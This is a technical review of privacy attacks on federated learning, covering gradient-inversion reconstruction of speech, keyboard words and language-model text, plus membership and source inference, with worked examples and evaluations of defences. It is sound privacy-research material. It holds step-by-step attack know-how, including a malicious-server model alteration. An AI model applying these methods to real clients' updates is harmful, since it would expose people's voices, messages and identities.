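Most reconstruction attacks use gradient matching, which Zhu and colleagues introduced for images in 2019. The attacker has the global model and one client's gradient. It makes up an input, calculates the gradient that this input would produce, and compares it with the client's. It then repeatedly adjusts the input until the two gradients match.

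Suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, and predicts wx from an input x. The right answer is y = 1 and the error is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. If the user's input was 3, the client sends a gradient of 6. The attacker guesses x = 2, which gives a gradient of 2, then x = 4, which gives 12, and gradually gets closer to 3. But if it had started from a negative guess, it would have ended at −2, which also gives 6, so a perfect match doesn't prove that the attacker has found the user's data.

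A larger model gives the attacker more numbers to match, which removes many of these false solutions. Suppose the same model also adds a bias b to wx, and b starts at zero. The gradient for the bias is the error, wx + b − y, which is 2 if the input was 3 and −3 if it was −2. The weight's gradient is the error times the input, so the attacker can recover the input without searching by dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient. If these are 6 and 2, the input was 3.

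Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient no longer recovers the input when the client averages gradients over several examples. If the inputs were 3 and 5, both with a right answer of 1, the average gradients are 13 for the weight and 3 for the bias, and dividing them gives 4.33, which is neither input. As *No More Guessing* explains, the attacker gets a weighted mixture of the examples, and separating them is the main difficulty for this kind of attack.

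### Rebuilding speech when the words are known

Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021) applied gradient matching to speech recognition in *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*. They assumed that the attacker has the gradient from one utterance and knows its transcript and length.

1. Fill every frame of the made-up utterance with random numbers. The model describes each frame with 26 numbers called MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), which summarise how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies.
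2. Generate 128 random changes, each to a single frame. Keep those that bring the made-up gradient closer in direction to the real one.
3. Add the kept changes to the utterance and repeat until progress stops.
4. Give the rebuilt MFCCs to a speaker recogniser, which compares them with five known recordings from each of 2,484 people.

Image attacks usually calculate the best direction for changing the input, but this requires second derivatives, which were impractical to compute for the speech model's error function. Trying random changes avoids this calculation but is slower. Rebuilding one utterance took three to six hours on one graphics processor, even though the attacker matched only the last layer's gradient.

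The researchers attacked 600 utterances of one to four seconds from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Given the reconstructions, the recogniser's first choice was the right speaker 34% of the time, and its top five included the right speaker 51% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.04% of the time. The recogniser scored 42% and 57% on the original recordings, so the reconstructions kept most of the information it could use. However, the known recordings came from the same collection, so the recogniser may have relied partly on the sound of the microphones and rooms.

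Further tests used only the 200 shortest utterances, of one to two seconds.

| What the attacker received | Right speaker ranked first |
|---|---|
| The original recordings | 42% |
| One gradient from one utterance | 40% |
| Average gradient of 2 utterances | 37% |
| Average gradient of 4 utterances | 19% |
| Average gradient of 8 utterances | 5% |
| Update after 2 steps on one utterance | 26.5% |
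| Update after 8 steps on one utterance | 24.5% |

Averaging eight utterances nearly defeated the attack, but it held up better against eight training steps. The learning rate was only 0.00001, so the model barely changed between steps and the eight gradients were probably similar. The researchers also cut the number of random changes from 128 to 8 for these tests, which may explain some of the drop from 40%. A client that fine-tunes with a normal learning rate would be harder to attack.

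The attack recovers the voice but not the words, and it failed when the attacker didn't know the transcript. For the length, a good estimate was enough. An attacker could guess the words of a common command such as "play music", but not those of a private conversation. *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (2021), by the same group, partly fills this gap. It describes how to recover the set of labels in a batch from the last layer's gradient alone. In speech recognition, the labels are the units of the transcript, but the set doesn't give their order, so an attacker would still have to work out the sentence.

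Dang and colleagues also used an untrained model with random weights. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on gradients from a trained recogniser, which makes smaller errors on most speech.

### Why dropout stopped the attack

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dang and colleagues found that switching off 10% of units cut the share of speakers correctly ranked first from 34% to 0.8%. When they switched off 20%, no speaker was correctly ranked first, and the right speaker was in the top five only 0.5% of the time. The recogniser trained with 20% dropout also got fewer words wrong on clean recordings, 9.2% instead of 10.5%.

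The attack fails because the attacker calculates its simulated gradient with all units switched on, while the client calculated the real one with some switched off. Even the user's exact recording would no longer produce a matching gradient. To get around this, the attacker would have to work out which units were off.

For images, later researchers did infer which units dropout had switched off. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that attackers can do this reliably when a batch has fewer than about four examples. Speech may be harder, because the recogniser applies the same layer to every frame, switching off a different random set of units each time, and one gradient combines all the frames. The 0% in the 2021 experiments therefore shows that dropout defeats an attacker who ignores it. An attacker who tried to infer the switched-off units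 might do better, but those experiments didn't test one.

### Rebuilding the sound itself

Li, Zhang and Liu (2023) went on to produce audio in *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*. They attacked a small model that recognises ten spoken words, such as "yes" and "stop", much like the detector for "Hey Google". In the experiment, the client took one training step on a single one-second clip.

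The attacker can calculate directly from the gradient which of the ten words the clip contained, so it doesn't need a transcript. It then searches for the sound features by gradient matching, with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and converts them into a waveform with standard signal-processing methods.

The researchers tried two kinds of features on 400 clips. A Mel-spectrogram records the energy in each of 32 frequency bands over time, and MFCCs compress that information further. They tested the rebuilt audio with a speaker-verification model, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. Audio from Mel-spectrograms passed as the original speaker 90.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for audio from MFCCs. The 90.5% rate is not comparable with the 34% from Dang and colleagues, because picking one speaker out of 2,484 is much harder than confirming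 that two recordings match.

The rebuilt Mel-spectrogram audio was also about as intelligible as audio made from the user's true features, scoring 0.80 against 0.81 on a standard intelligibility measure. For MFCCs, the rebuilt audio scored 0.43 and audio from the true features scored 0.79. The true MFCCs therefore held enough detail for intelligible speech, but the attacker's search did not recover it.

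A different search might have rebuilt the MFCCs more accurately. Li and colleagues normalised their MFCCs, and the average squared error of the rebuilt ones was about 5,700. If they measured this on the normalised values, a typical error was about 75 times the ordinary variation in the data, which suggests that the search ran far out of range. Dang and colleagues started from values between −1 and 1, moved in small steps and rebuilt normalised MFCCs with an average error of 0.25. Switching a model from Mel-spectrograms to MFCCs would make Li and colleagues' attack fail, but an attack with a different search might still work.

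### Reading typed words from the output layer

An attacker who only wants to know which words a user typed does not need a search. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the next-word prediction model from Google's keyboard, Gboard, and attacked updates they made from it. The model chooses among 9,502 dictionary words. Its output layer has one bias for each word, and raising that bias makes the model more likely to suggest the word.

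At each position in a sentence, the model calculates a score z_k for every word k, and the bias b_k is one of the terms it adds up to get that score. It turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = e^{z_k} / Σ_j e^{z_j}

If the user typed word i, the error is J = −log p(i), which is the same as −z_i + log Σ_j e^{z_j}. The bias adds directly to the score, so the gradient for b_k equals the gradient for z_k:

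- for the typed word, ∂J/∂b_i = p(i) − 1, which is negative
- for every other word, ∂J/∂b_k = p(k), which is positive

Training moves each bias against its gradient, so it raises the bias of the typed word and lowers all the others. Over a whole text, the gradients add up to

∂J/∂b_k = Σ_t p_t(k) − n_k

where p_t(k) is the probability of word k at position t and n_k is the number of times the user typed it. A word that the user never typed always has a positive total. A typed word has a negative total unless the model expected it more often than it appeared.

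The next example has a dictionary of three words and a user who types "no", "maybe" and "yes".

| Position | Probabilities of "yes", "no", "maybe" | Word typed | Gradient for "yes" | Gradient for "no" | Gradient for "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | no | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | maybe | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | yes | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

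The attacker correctly finds "no" and "maybe" but misses "yes", because the model repeatedly gave it a high probability. This would rarely happen with a vocabulary of 9,502 words, since most of them have a tiny probability at any position. The words the attacker would miss are very common ones, which reveal the least.

*iDLG* (2020) found the label of a single training image, such as "dog", by looking for the one output with a negative gradient. The same method leaks much more from a text model than from an image classifier, because the text model's labels are the user's own words.

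Suliman and Leith demonstrate the attack on the sentence "learning online is not so private". After one training step with a learning rate of 0.001, only the biases of those six words had changed in the direction that marks a typed word, each by slightly less than 0.001. This matches the formula, which gives a change of 0.001 × (1 − Σ_t p_t(k)). The bias for "online" changed by 0.000994, so the model had given that word a total probability of about 0.006.

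The paper appears to have the sign reversed, however. It lists the six values of θ1 − θ0 as negative, and its procedure selects the negative entries. But its description of training subtracts the gradient, which makes the values for typed words positive. The printed procedure would therefore select almost every word in the dictionary except the ones the user typed if it were applied to an ordinary update. The printed table probably shows θ0 − θ1. It is safer to state the rule in terms of the gradient, which is negative for a typed word.

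### Putting the words in order

A list of words may already be sensitive, but an attacker can also use a personalised model to help find their order. If the phone trained the model for long enough on "see you at eight", the model will tend to suggest "you" after "see". Suliman and Leith use this tendency to recover word order in three steps.

1. Start a sentence with one of the recovered words and have the personalised model, θ1, predict the next word. Set the probability of every word that isn't on the recovered list to zero and take the most likely of the rest. Continue until the sentence is complete.
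2. Do this once for each recovered word. This produces as many sentences as there are words, far more than the user typed.
3. Rank the sentences by how much less surprising they became during training:

score = (PP₀ − PP₁) / PP₀

A sentence's PP is the sum of −log p over its words, and its score is the fraction by which PP falls from the global model θ0 to the personalised model θ1. A sentence whose PP falls from 20 to 8 scores 0.6, while a stock phrase that falls from 10 to 9 scores only 0.1. The user may never have typed the stock phrase, since it was already likely under the global model. Comparing the two models separates the effect of the user's data from that of earlier training.

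The researchers tested the attack on 16 to 256 American text messages of four words each. It recovered words about equally well regardless of the number of messages, the batch size or the amount of training. It could not recover every word, because the model replaces any word outside its dictionary with a placeholder, which hid many names and slang words.

The rebuilt sentences were closer to the originals after 100 passes over the data than after 50, and closer still after 1,000. The FedAvg example at the start of this reference used only five. When a client took a single step, the attacker could sometimes recover good sentences by exaggerating the update, replacing θ1 with θ1 + s(θ1 − θ0). This has the same effect as the client taking one much larger step. Four-word messages are also an easy case, since the attacker has to choose only three words after the first.

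Gradient matching did much worse on the same kind of text. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, it reconstructed "how are you" as "how are venue". Small errors do more damage in text than in images because they can change one word into another, whereas a picture with slightly wrong colours is still recognisable.

### How much noise the word attack survives

A client could hide its words by adding random noise to the update, but how well this works depends on when it adds the noise. Suliman and Leith tried adding it at two different points.

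In one defence, the client adds noise to the gradient at every training step. The noise moves some biases the wrong way, so the attacker's list includes words the user never typed. In a test with 256 messages, the list grew to about 600 words, only about 300 of them real. The biases for real words changed more, so the attacker could discard words whose biases changed less than a cut-off. This made the attack work almost as well as before, even with a noise level of 0.1.

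The client can instead add noise once, to the finished model. A noise level of 0.01 was enough to badly damage the attack on clients that had trained for many steps. On clients that had trained for one step, the attack worked only with noise up to about 0.0001.

The first method looks weaker than it is because the client multiplies the noise at each step by the learning rate of 0.001. Suliman and Leith estimate that a level of 0.1 over 1,000 passes equals about 0.018 added once. But with 256 messages in batches of 32, 1,000 passes make 8,000 steps, and the noise adds up to 0.001 × 0.1 × √8,000, or about 0.009. That is just under the level at which noise on the finished model broke the attack, so the two results are consistent. The single-step result also makes sense, because one step changes the bias of a typed word by at most about 0.001 for each time the user typed it, and noise of a similar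 size hides the change.

The keyboard attack predates Google's later protections for Gboard and relied on a dictionary of whole words. Large language models instead split text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, so an unusual name becomes several ordinary tokens rather than a placeholder that would hide it.

### The token limit

Large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The length of this list, d, is the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 for a small model such as GPT-2 and 4,096 for some larger ones. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that uses these embeddings to recover whole batches of text from an honest client's gradient, without changing the model.

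In a transformer's attention layers, the model multiplies the embeddings Z by a weight matrix to get a new set of numbers, Q = ZW. The gradient for W is then

∂J/∂W = Zᵀ (∂J/∂Q)

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the user's tokens. The attacker can't see the individual embeddings, but it knows they lie in the span of the columns.

Suppose d is 3 and the user typed two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each column is a weighted sum of these embeddings, so it lies in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. The attacker measures how far the embedding of every token in the vocabulary is from this plane. The two tokens the user typed are at distance zero. A token with the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.8 away, so the attacker rules it out.

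To find the order of the tokens, the attacker repeats the test one layer up, where a token's representation depends on the tokens before it. The attacker extends a partial sentence by each candidate token and keeps the extensions whose representations still lie in the space. In bidirectional models, a token's representation depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to try many more combinations.

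The method works only if the user's text has fewer tokens than d. If the user in the example had typed a third token, with the embedding (0, 0, 1), the columns would have filled all three dimensions and every token in the vocabulary would have passed the test. Below that limit, the attack recovered batches of up to 128 sentences almost perfectly, including on the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa-2. Larger models expose more text because the limit rises with d, and a model with 4,096 dimensions reaches it at 128 sentences of 32 tokens.

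The test is also fragile, because it requires a real token to lie almost exactly in the space, and a little noise in the gradient moves the space. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a search. The attacker adjusts made-up embeddings to bring them as close as possible to the space, then looks up the nearest tokens. With a noise level of 0.001 added to the gradient, this attack still got a word-overlap score above 70%, while the older attack's score fell to almost nothing. The score ignores word order, so a high value doesn't guarantee readable sentences. On a model that reads in both directions, the score was about 60% for batches of up to 16 texts.

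### Taking sentences out of the mixture

An attacker who sees only an average of several clients' gradients usually has more tokens to recover than the limit allows. Shrikanth and colleagues found a way around this limit for an attacker who is also a participant. The attacker subtracts its own gradient from the average, then repeats three steps on the remainder.

1. It makes a list of the tokens that the clients used and builds candidate sentences from them. It favours continuations that suit the gradient of the output layer and read like natural language.
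2. It calculates the gradient that each candidate would produce and checks whether that gradient is present in the mixture. If the candidate is real, several of its tokens should appear there at the same scale.
3. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences. This leaves a simpler mixture, in which it may find sentences that it missed before.

Suppose two sentences have the gradients (3, 1) and (0.2, 0.5). Their average is (1.6, 0.75), in which the larger first gradient nearly hides the second. Once the attacker has confirmed the first sentence, it subtracts half of that sentence's gradient, (1.5, 0.5), from the average. This leaves (0.1, 0.25), which is half the gradient of the second sentence.

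In one test, four clients each had 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens, which together made about 2.7 times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. The attacker recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on the first pass and 49 more on later passes. With four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, the attacker recovered at best 80.2% of sentences exactly. The recovered text included names, phone numbers and addresses from old Enron emails.

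The method recovered 41% to 43% of the sentences in a mixture of 512 short ones, whether they came from 64 clients or from four, and almost none in much larger mixtures. It also does worse on longer sentences. The paper's summary gives a precision of 100%, but in a test on emails, 80% of accepted sentences were correct for sentences of up to 64 tokens, and 67% for those of up to 96.

The study uses the name FedAvg for a simpler kind of training than most deployments use, in which every client calculates one raw gradient at the same global model and the server averages them. In ordinary FedAvg, a client takes several local steps, so its gradients after the first come from a model that no one else has. However, Shrikanth and colleagues report that recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. That is hard to reconcile with a method that checks candidates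 against gradients at the global model, unless the local steps barely changed the weights.

The attack also works best on models with an internal design called parallel-residual and separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. Small models for phones usually use one table for both. On GPT-2, which has a shared table and a different internal design, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, only 38 of them correct. The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, a way of combining updates that keeps little more than the sign of each change. It also recovered nothing at any noise level tested. But the older attack on the token limit collapsed under noise too until Kalikman and colleagues changed its search method, so a similar change may make this one work.

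### Text from adapters

A client that trains a LoRA adapter sends far fewer numbers than one that trains the full model, which lowers the limit on how many tokens an attacker can recover. The gradient for one of the adapter's matrices has only as many columns as the adapter's rank, usually between 1 and 64. The method in *DAGER* can recover at most that many tokens from this gradient, which may be less than one sentence.

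*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this with a dishonest server. Before training starts, the server alters the pretrained model that the clients download and chooses the starting values of the adapters.

1. The server gives each position in a sentence a distinctive code, with very large values in two places. The model adds this code to the embedding of whichever token stands there.
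2. It sets up most of the layers to pass the embeddings on unchanged, so that tokens don't mix on the way through.
3. It sets up each adapter so that one column of its gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in which the token at a chosen position has by far the largest weight. The server divides by that weight, subtracts the position code and looks up the token.

In this way, the server can recover four tokens from an adapter of rank 4, or 16 by using the adapters in four layers. For texts of 16 tokens, recovery was perfect or nearly so on three of the four models tested, but it fell as the texts got longer. With several texts in a batch, each column holds an average over the tokens at the same position in all the texts, and the server has to guess which tokens would produce that average. It recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of 8, 86% to 91% from batches of 16, and 42%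 to 52% from batches of 64.

The altered model is useless for its real task, but Sami and colleagues argue that clients may not notice, because phones train in the background and the server needs only one round. The memorising adapter of Shi and colleagues left the model working as well as before but required public text resembling the clients' data. The two attacks show that an adapter's small size doesn't protect the text from a server that can choose what the client trains. An honest-but-curious server would still face the low token limit.

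### Which conditions decide success

The results for text and speech contrast with those of the most careful study of images, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. It tested gradient matching on modern image classifiers under conditions that favour the attacker: one image, one training step and a known label. At normal image resolution, the attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of the five classifiers, Swin-T, and with a second image in the batch it recovered only noise. The attack also failed on all three object detectors when they were trained in the usual way.

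To check that the attacks hadn't failed for lack of effort, the researchers moved step by step from random noise towards the true image, comparing each step with ten random steps of the same size. For the detectors, a random step usually improved the match more than the step towards the image did, so an attacker starting from noise would have had nothing to guide them to the image. For other models, the step towards the image did improve the match more, but the attack still failed, probably because many different images produce nearly the same gradient, as 3 and −2 did in the one-weight example.

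Small details of a model's design affected whether its images could be recovered. For ResNet-18, an older classifier, this depended on whether its layers rescaled the data before or after the main calculation. The study tested only one target per setting and excluded attackers who alter the model or have learned what typical images look like. It also warns that small networks with low-resolution inputs, common in medical imaging, resemble the designs that did leak. The keyword model that Li and colleagues attacked is of this kind, with two convolution layers and an input of only 32 by 32 numbers.

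The study leaves open whether these findings apply to other kinds of data, and there is good reason to think they don't apply to text. An image can change by any small amount, so countless images lie close to the right one, but a token must come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can test every possibility. The successful text attacks do this instead of searching blindly. The attacker can also check a finished sentence by calculating its gradient. Dang and colleagues' method for speech offers no such check, so an attacker using it couldn't tell which third of the identifications were right.

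| Attack | Observer | Training on the client | Amount of data | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, voice | Server | One step, or up to eight tiny ones | One utterance, weaker with four | The transcript, and no dropout |
| Li and colleagues, audio | Server | One step | One clip of one second | Mel-spectrogram input |
| Suliman and Leith, words | Server | Any number of steps tested | Up to 256 short messages | The output layer |
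| Suliman and Leith, sentences | Server | Many passes, or one exaggerated step | Up to 256 short messages | The output layer |
| *DAGER*, text | Server | Mainly one step | Fewer tokens than the hidden dimension | Precise gradients |
| Shrikanth and colleagues, text | Participant | One raw gradient per client | Several times the hidden dimension | A suitable model design |
| Sami and colleagues, text | Dishonest server | One gradient | Half the tokens from 64 short texts | Clients that load an altered model |

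Batch size matters in nearly every row, but how much depends on the attack. Two images can be too many for gradient matching, while a text attack may separate a hundred sentences. An attacker who reads words from the output layer doesn't need to separate the examples, because they want only the total across the batch. A client that kept its output layer on the device would not send the biases this attack reads.

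More local steps make it harder to match a client's gradient, although the experiments in *DAGER* also cover FedAvg, so a few steps don't always stop an attack. But these steps also fit the model more closely to the user's sentences, and Suliman and Leith recovered word order best from the clients that had trained longest. A client therefore can't protect itself from both kinds of attack just by choosing how long to train.

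Most of these tests don't cover personalised speech models. Fine-tuning one on a few minutes of speech usually takes many steps on many utterances, while the two speech studies tested at most eight tiny steps on one utterance. Their results therefore don't show that an attacker could recover a recording from a personalised recogniser. Neither study tried the method that worked on the keyboard, which here would mean using the recogniser itself to find phrases that became more likely after training.

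## Telling whose data a model was trained on

An attacker who already has a copy of a recording or message may only want to know whether it was in the training data, whether the person in it contributed any data, or which client held it. An update can reveal these facts even when the attacker can't reconstruct the recording or message from it, because they contain far less information.

### What a clinic's model could confirm

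Suppose several clinics jointly train a speech recogniser on recorded consultations. A recording then leaks in which a politician describes an addiction, and she says it is fake. Record membership is the question of whether this recording was in the training data. If an attacker shows that it was, they also show that the recording is genuine.

Subject membership inference tests whether any of a person's data was used to train a model. Tseng, Kao and Lee (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models*, give the example of a celebrity whose voice is detected in a model trained on clinic recordings, which reveals that the celebrity used a clinic. The attacker could run such a test with public interviews and wouldn't need a clinic recording.

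Source inference means working out which client held a record. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose COVID-19. Knowing that someone's record was in the training data shows only that they had a test, but knowing which hospital held it may expose them to discrimination if that hospital is in a high-risk area. Among the clinics in the example above, the source could be an addiction service or a family doctor.

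When each client is one person, tracing a record to a client identifies its author. For example, if a newspaper published an anonymous message that a whistleblower had sent from a phone that takes part in federated learning, a server that kept every phone's model could look for the model that best fits the message.

Researchers have to test record and subject membership differently. *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (2024) tests record membership on seen and unseen recordings from the same speakers, so an attack can't succeed just by recognising voices. It tests speaker membership only on recordings that were not in the training data, which prevents an attack from succeeding by recognising a recording.

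### Why models fit their own training records better

Training reduces a model's error on its training records more than on similar new ones. The size of this gap is easy to calculate for a model with one weight, w, and the error ½(w − x)². Suppose a user's records are numbers x with variance σ², and training sets w to the mean of n of them. The expected errors are

training record: ½σ²(1 − 1/n)

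new record from the same user: ½σ²(1 + 1/n)

The expected error is σ²/n lower on the n training records than on new ones, because each training record pulls the mean slightly towards itself. If the variance σ² is 1, a model trained on five records has an expected error of 0.4 on those records and 0.6 on new ones. With 500 records, the errors are 0.499 and 0.501.

An attacker who measures a model's error, or loss, on one record can compare two explanations for it with a likelihood ratio:

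Λ = p(loss | record was in the training data) / p(loss | record was not)

The attacker guesses "member" when Λ exceeds a threshold. By a standard result in statistics, no other test based on the same loss finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

Suppose copies of a recogniser trained on a certain sentence have an average loss of 1.0 on it, and copies not trained on it have an average loss of 2.0. Both sets of losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target model's loss is 0.8, the likelihood ratio Λ is e^(−0.08)/e^(−2.88), or about 16. If only one in 100 candidate sentences was in the training data, this ratio raises the odds that the sentence was included from 1:99 to about 16:99, a probability of only 14%.

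A model's expected loss on a sentence depends on the sentence itself as well as on whether the model was trained on it. Any speech recogniser handles "play music" well, so a low loss on that phrase is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. LiRA and similar attacks therefore need shadow models, some trained on the sentence and some not, to estimate the average loss in each case.

An attacker who holds a client's update can also use gradients to test whether a record was in the training data. If the client takes one training step, its update is proportional to the sum of its records' gradients. Suppose two records have the gradients (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which add up to (3, 2, 0). The attacker multiplies a candidate record's gradient by this sum, entry by entry, and adds the results. The first record scores 9, while an unrelated record with the gradient (0, 0, 3) scores 0. In a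 large model, the gradients of unrelated records often overlap little, so records used in training tend to score higher than others.

### Finding the client that held a record

*Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) defined source inference for an honest-but-curious server and derived the best guess from Bayes' rule. The server calculates the loss of each client's model on a record and picks the client with the lowest loss. If three clients' models have losses of 1.4, 0.3 and 1.1, it picks the second client.

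Hu and colleagues extended the attack to clients that send gradients and to clients that share only their predictions on a public data set. When clients sent whole models, the attack identified the right client up to 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, an advantage of about 0.63. The server has to know beforehand that the record was in someone's training data. Another participant couldn't use this method, because it receives only the global model.

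A client's model may also have a low loss on a record just because the client holds similar ones. Hu and colleagues found that the attack works best when clients' models overfit, which they attribute mainly to differences between clients' data. If one hospital treats most COVID-19 patients, its model may fit every COVID-19 record best, including those from other hospitals. The attack would be right about most of these patients but name the wrong hospital for the few treated elsewhere.

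### Does personalisation make membership easier to infer?

Personalisation arguably makes membership easier to infer because a personalised model learns from less data than a shared one, so it can fit each record more closely. The closer fit widens the gap between how well the model fits its training records and how well it fits new ones, which helps an attacker tell them apart.

In the one-weight model, the gap grows as the client has less data, but it is smaller if the client doesn't fit its data fully. With the learning rate of 0.2 from the earlier examples, one training step produces 20% of the full gap and ten steps produce 89%. A penalty like Ditto's, which keeps the personal model close to the global one, divides the gap by 1 + λ. A lightly fine-tuned model may therefore leak little about individual records.

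The gap helps an attacker only if it is large compared with the ordinary variation between records. With five training records, the gap is 0.2, but the error on a new record has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so the error on one record is weak evidence.

Subject membership inference relies on the gap between a model's error on one person's records and its error on other people's. Suppose the model has trained on 500 of a user's records, and another person's values are centred 1.0 away from the user's. The model's expected error is 0.5 higher on the other person's records than on new records from the user, while the gap between the user's seen and unseen records is only 0.002. Training on more of one person's data makes each record harder to detect, but the person can still be detected.

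Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a record was used to train IFCA, which trains one model per cluster of clients. They divided 50,000 images of handwritten digits among 200 clients and rotated the images of a majority group and a minority group of clients by different amounts. The server used shadow models to attack each group's model. The image counts below assume 250 images per client, as in their main experiments.

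| Minority's share of clients | Images used to train the minority's model | Attack accuracy on that model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 81% |
| 30% | 15,000 | 63% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 52% |

When the minority was 10% of clients, the attack on the majority's model was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the argument, but the attack was on cluster models, not the models of single clients, which would have trained on only 250 images each. The server trained its shadow models on a single pool of 10,000 images. These shadow models may have resembled the minority's model more than the majority's, which would make the majority look safer than it was.

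The proposed remedy, IFCA-MIR, lets clients choose a safer cluster. Every few rounds, the server attacks each cluster model and tells the clients how accurate the attack was. A client then picks the model with the lowest value of

α × (loss on its own data) + β × (attack accuracy), with α + β = 1

Suppose a client's loss is 0.30 on the minority's model and 0.40 on the majority's, and the attack accuracies are 0.81 and 0.52. With equal weights on loss and attack accuracy, the totals are 0.555 and 0.46, so the client moves to the majority. It would stay with the minority only if α, the weight on loss, were above about 0.74.

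This reduced the number of clients whose model exceeded the attack accuracy they were willing to accept. But the average attack accuracy on the minority's model rose from 76.1% to 79.1% for the digits, and rose slightly on two other image collections. This is expected from the mechanism, since every client that leaves takes its data out of the cluster. The digit models' average accuracy also fell from 81.6% to 79.7%.

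The clients that leave also give up the model that suited them best, and they have to trust the server to measure the risk. Jung and colleagues suggest that clients that don't trust the server could run the attacks themselves, but small devices may not have the computing power.

### Large shared models can hide individual records

By the same reasoning, a model trained on a huge and varied collection should reveal little about any one record. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested two models that answer questions about sound, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. Both have published training data, so they knew which recordings had been used in training.

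One study first tried to separate training recordings from test recordings without using either of the models under attack. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, a simple classifier that used only acoustic features had an AUC of 0.998. The membership attack on Audio Flamingo 3 had an AUC of 0.938, and its scores were strongly correlated with the classifier's (0.78). The attack may therefore have detected differences between the training and test recordings rather than anything the model had memorised.

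On two collections where the model-free classifiers did no better than chance, the attacks had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.52. These attacks used only the models' output probabilities, so the result doesn't rule out leaks through weights or updates.

Dong and colleagues also argue that the models remember a pairing of voice and words. Replacing the original audio with silence, noise or a synthetic voice reduced the attacks to chance. But the effect was large only on collections where recording differences could explain it, because changing the audio would remove those differences too. On the parliamentary speeches in VoxPopuli, for example, the attack on Audio Flamingo 3 had an AUC of 0.62, while the acoustic classifier had an AUC of 0.667 without using the model.

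### Detecting a speaker in a speech model

Research on speaker-level membership mostly concerns centrally trained models. None of the four speech studies below used federated learning, and their attackers saw only a model's outputs, not client updates.

Tseng and colleagues attacked four general-purpose speech models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They fed each model several utterances from one person and measured how similar its internal representations of them were, expecting more similarity if the person's speech was in the training data. Using a small network trained to compare the representations, they reported AUCs of at least 0.9995 for detecting whether a speaker was in the training data and 0.83 to 0.94 for single utterances.

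Those figures are probably too high. Tseng and colleagues took their "seen" speakers from a training part of LibriSpeech and their "unseen" ones from its development and test parts. Dong and colleagues later built an acoustic classifier that separated LibriSpeech's training and test recordings almost perfectly without using any speech model. Tseng and colleagues also took unseen speakers from a different collection, but that doesn't fix the problem, because those recordings differ even more from the training ones.

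*SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) attacks speaker recognisers, which learn to place recordings of one person close together and those of different people far apart. A recogniser does these better for the speakers it was trained on, so the attack combines 103 measures of how well it does both to infer whether a speaker was in the training data. Chen, Zhang and Song divided the speakers in each collection into training and non-training groups themselves.

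On VoxCeleb-2, a large collection of celebrity recordings, the attack found 5.6% to 33.8% of training speakers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, depending on the recogniser. None of the attacker's recordings were in the training data. With only ten recordings per person, it found 10.2% on average. If one in 100 candidates were a training speaker, about half of the people the ten-recording attack flagged would be training speakers.

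The attack was weaker on KeSpeech, a Chinese speech dataset. Chen and colleagues suspect the reason is that KeSpeech has fewer recordings per person, about 16 in training compared with 95 in VoxCeleb-2. Their explanation fits the one-weight example, where more data from a person makes that person easier to detect. A personalised model is the extreme case, because all of its fine-tuning data come from one person.

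*Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (Shah, Szurley and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on speech recognisers that compares how many words they get wrong. Strong measures against overfitting reduced the attack's overall accuracy to 52%, but it still identified training recordings from 25.3% of speakers with a precision above 75%. This result is convincing only if the attack flagged many recordings per speaker. If it flagged two per speaker, and half the candidate recordings were in the training data, guessing would give perfect precision for a quarter of speakers.

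*Hearing the Whispers* comes closest to personalisation, because its text-to-speech models were fine-tuned on 3,000 or 5,000 recordings from fewer than 50 people. The attacker gives the model a recording and its transcript, has it read the transcript in the same voice, and compares the result with the original. With three recordings per person, the attack on one model identified 85% of training speakers at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack on single recordings identified 28% of the training recordings at the same rate, and it still worked when the recordings outside the training set came from the training speakers. The 85% figure is based on few people, so the low false-positive rate depends on repeated tests of the same unseen voices.

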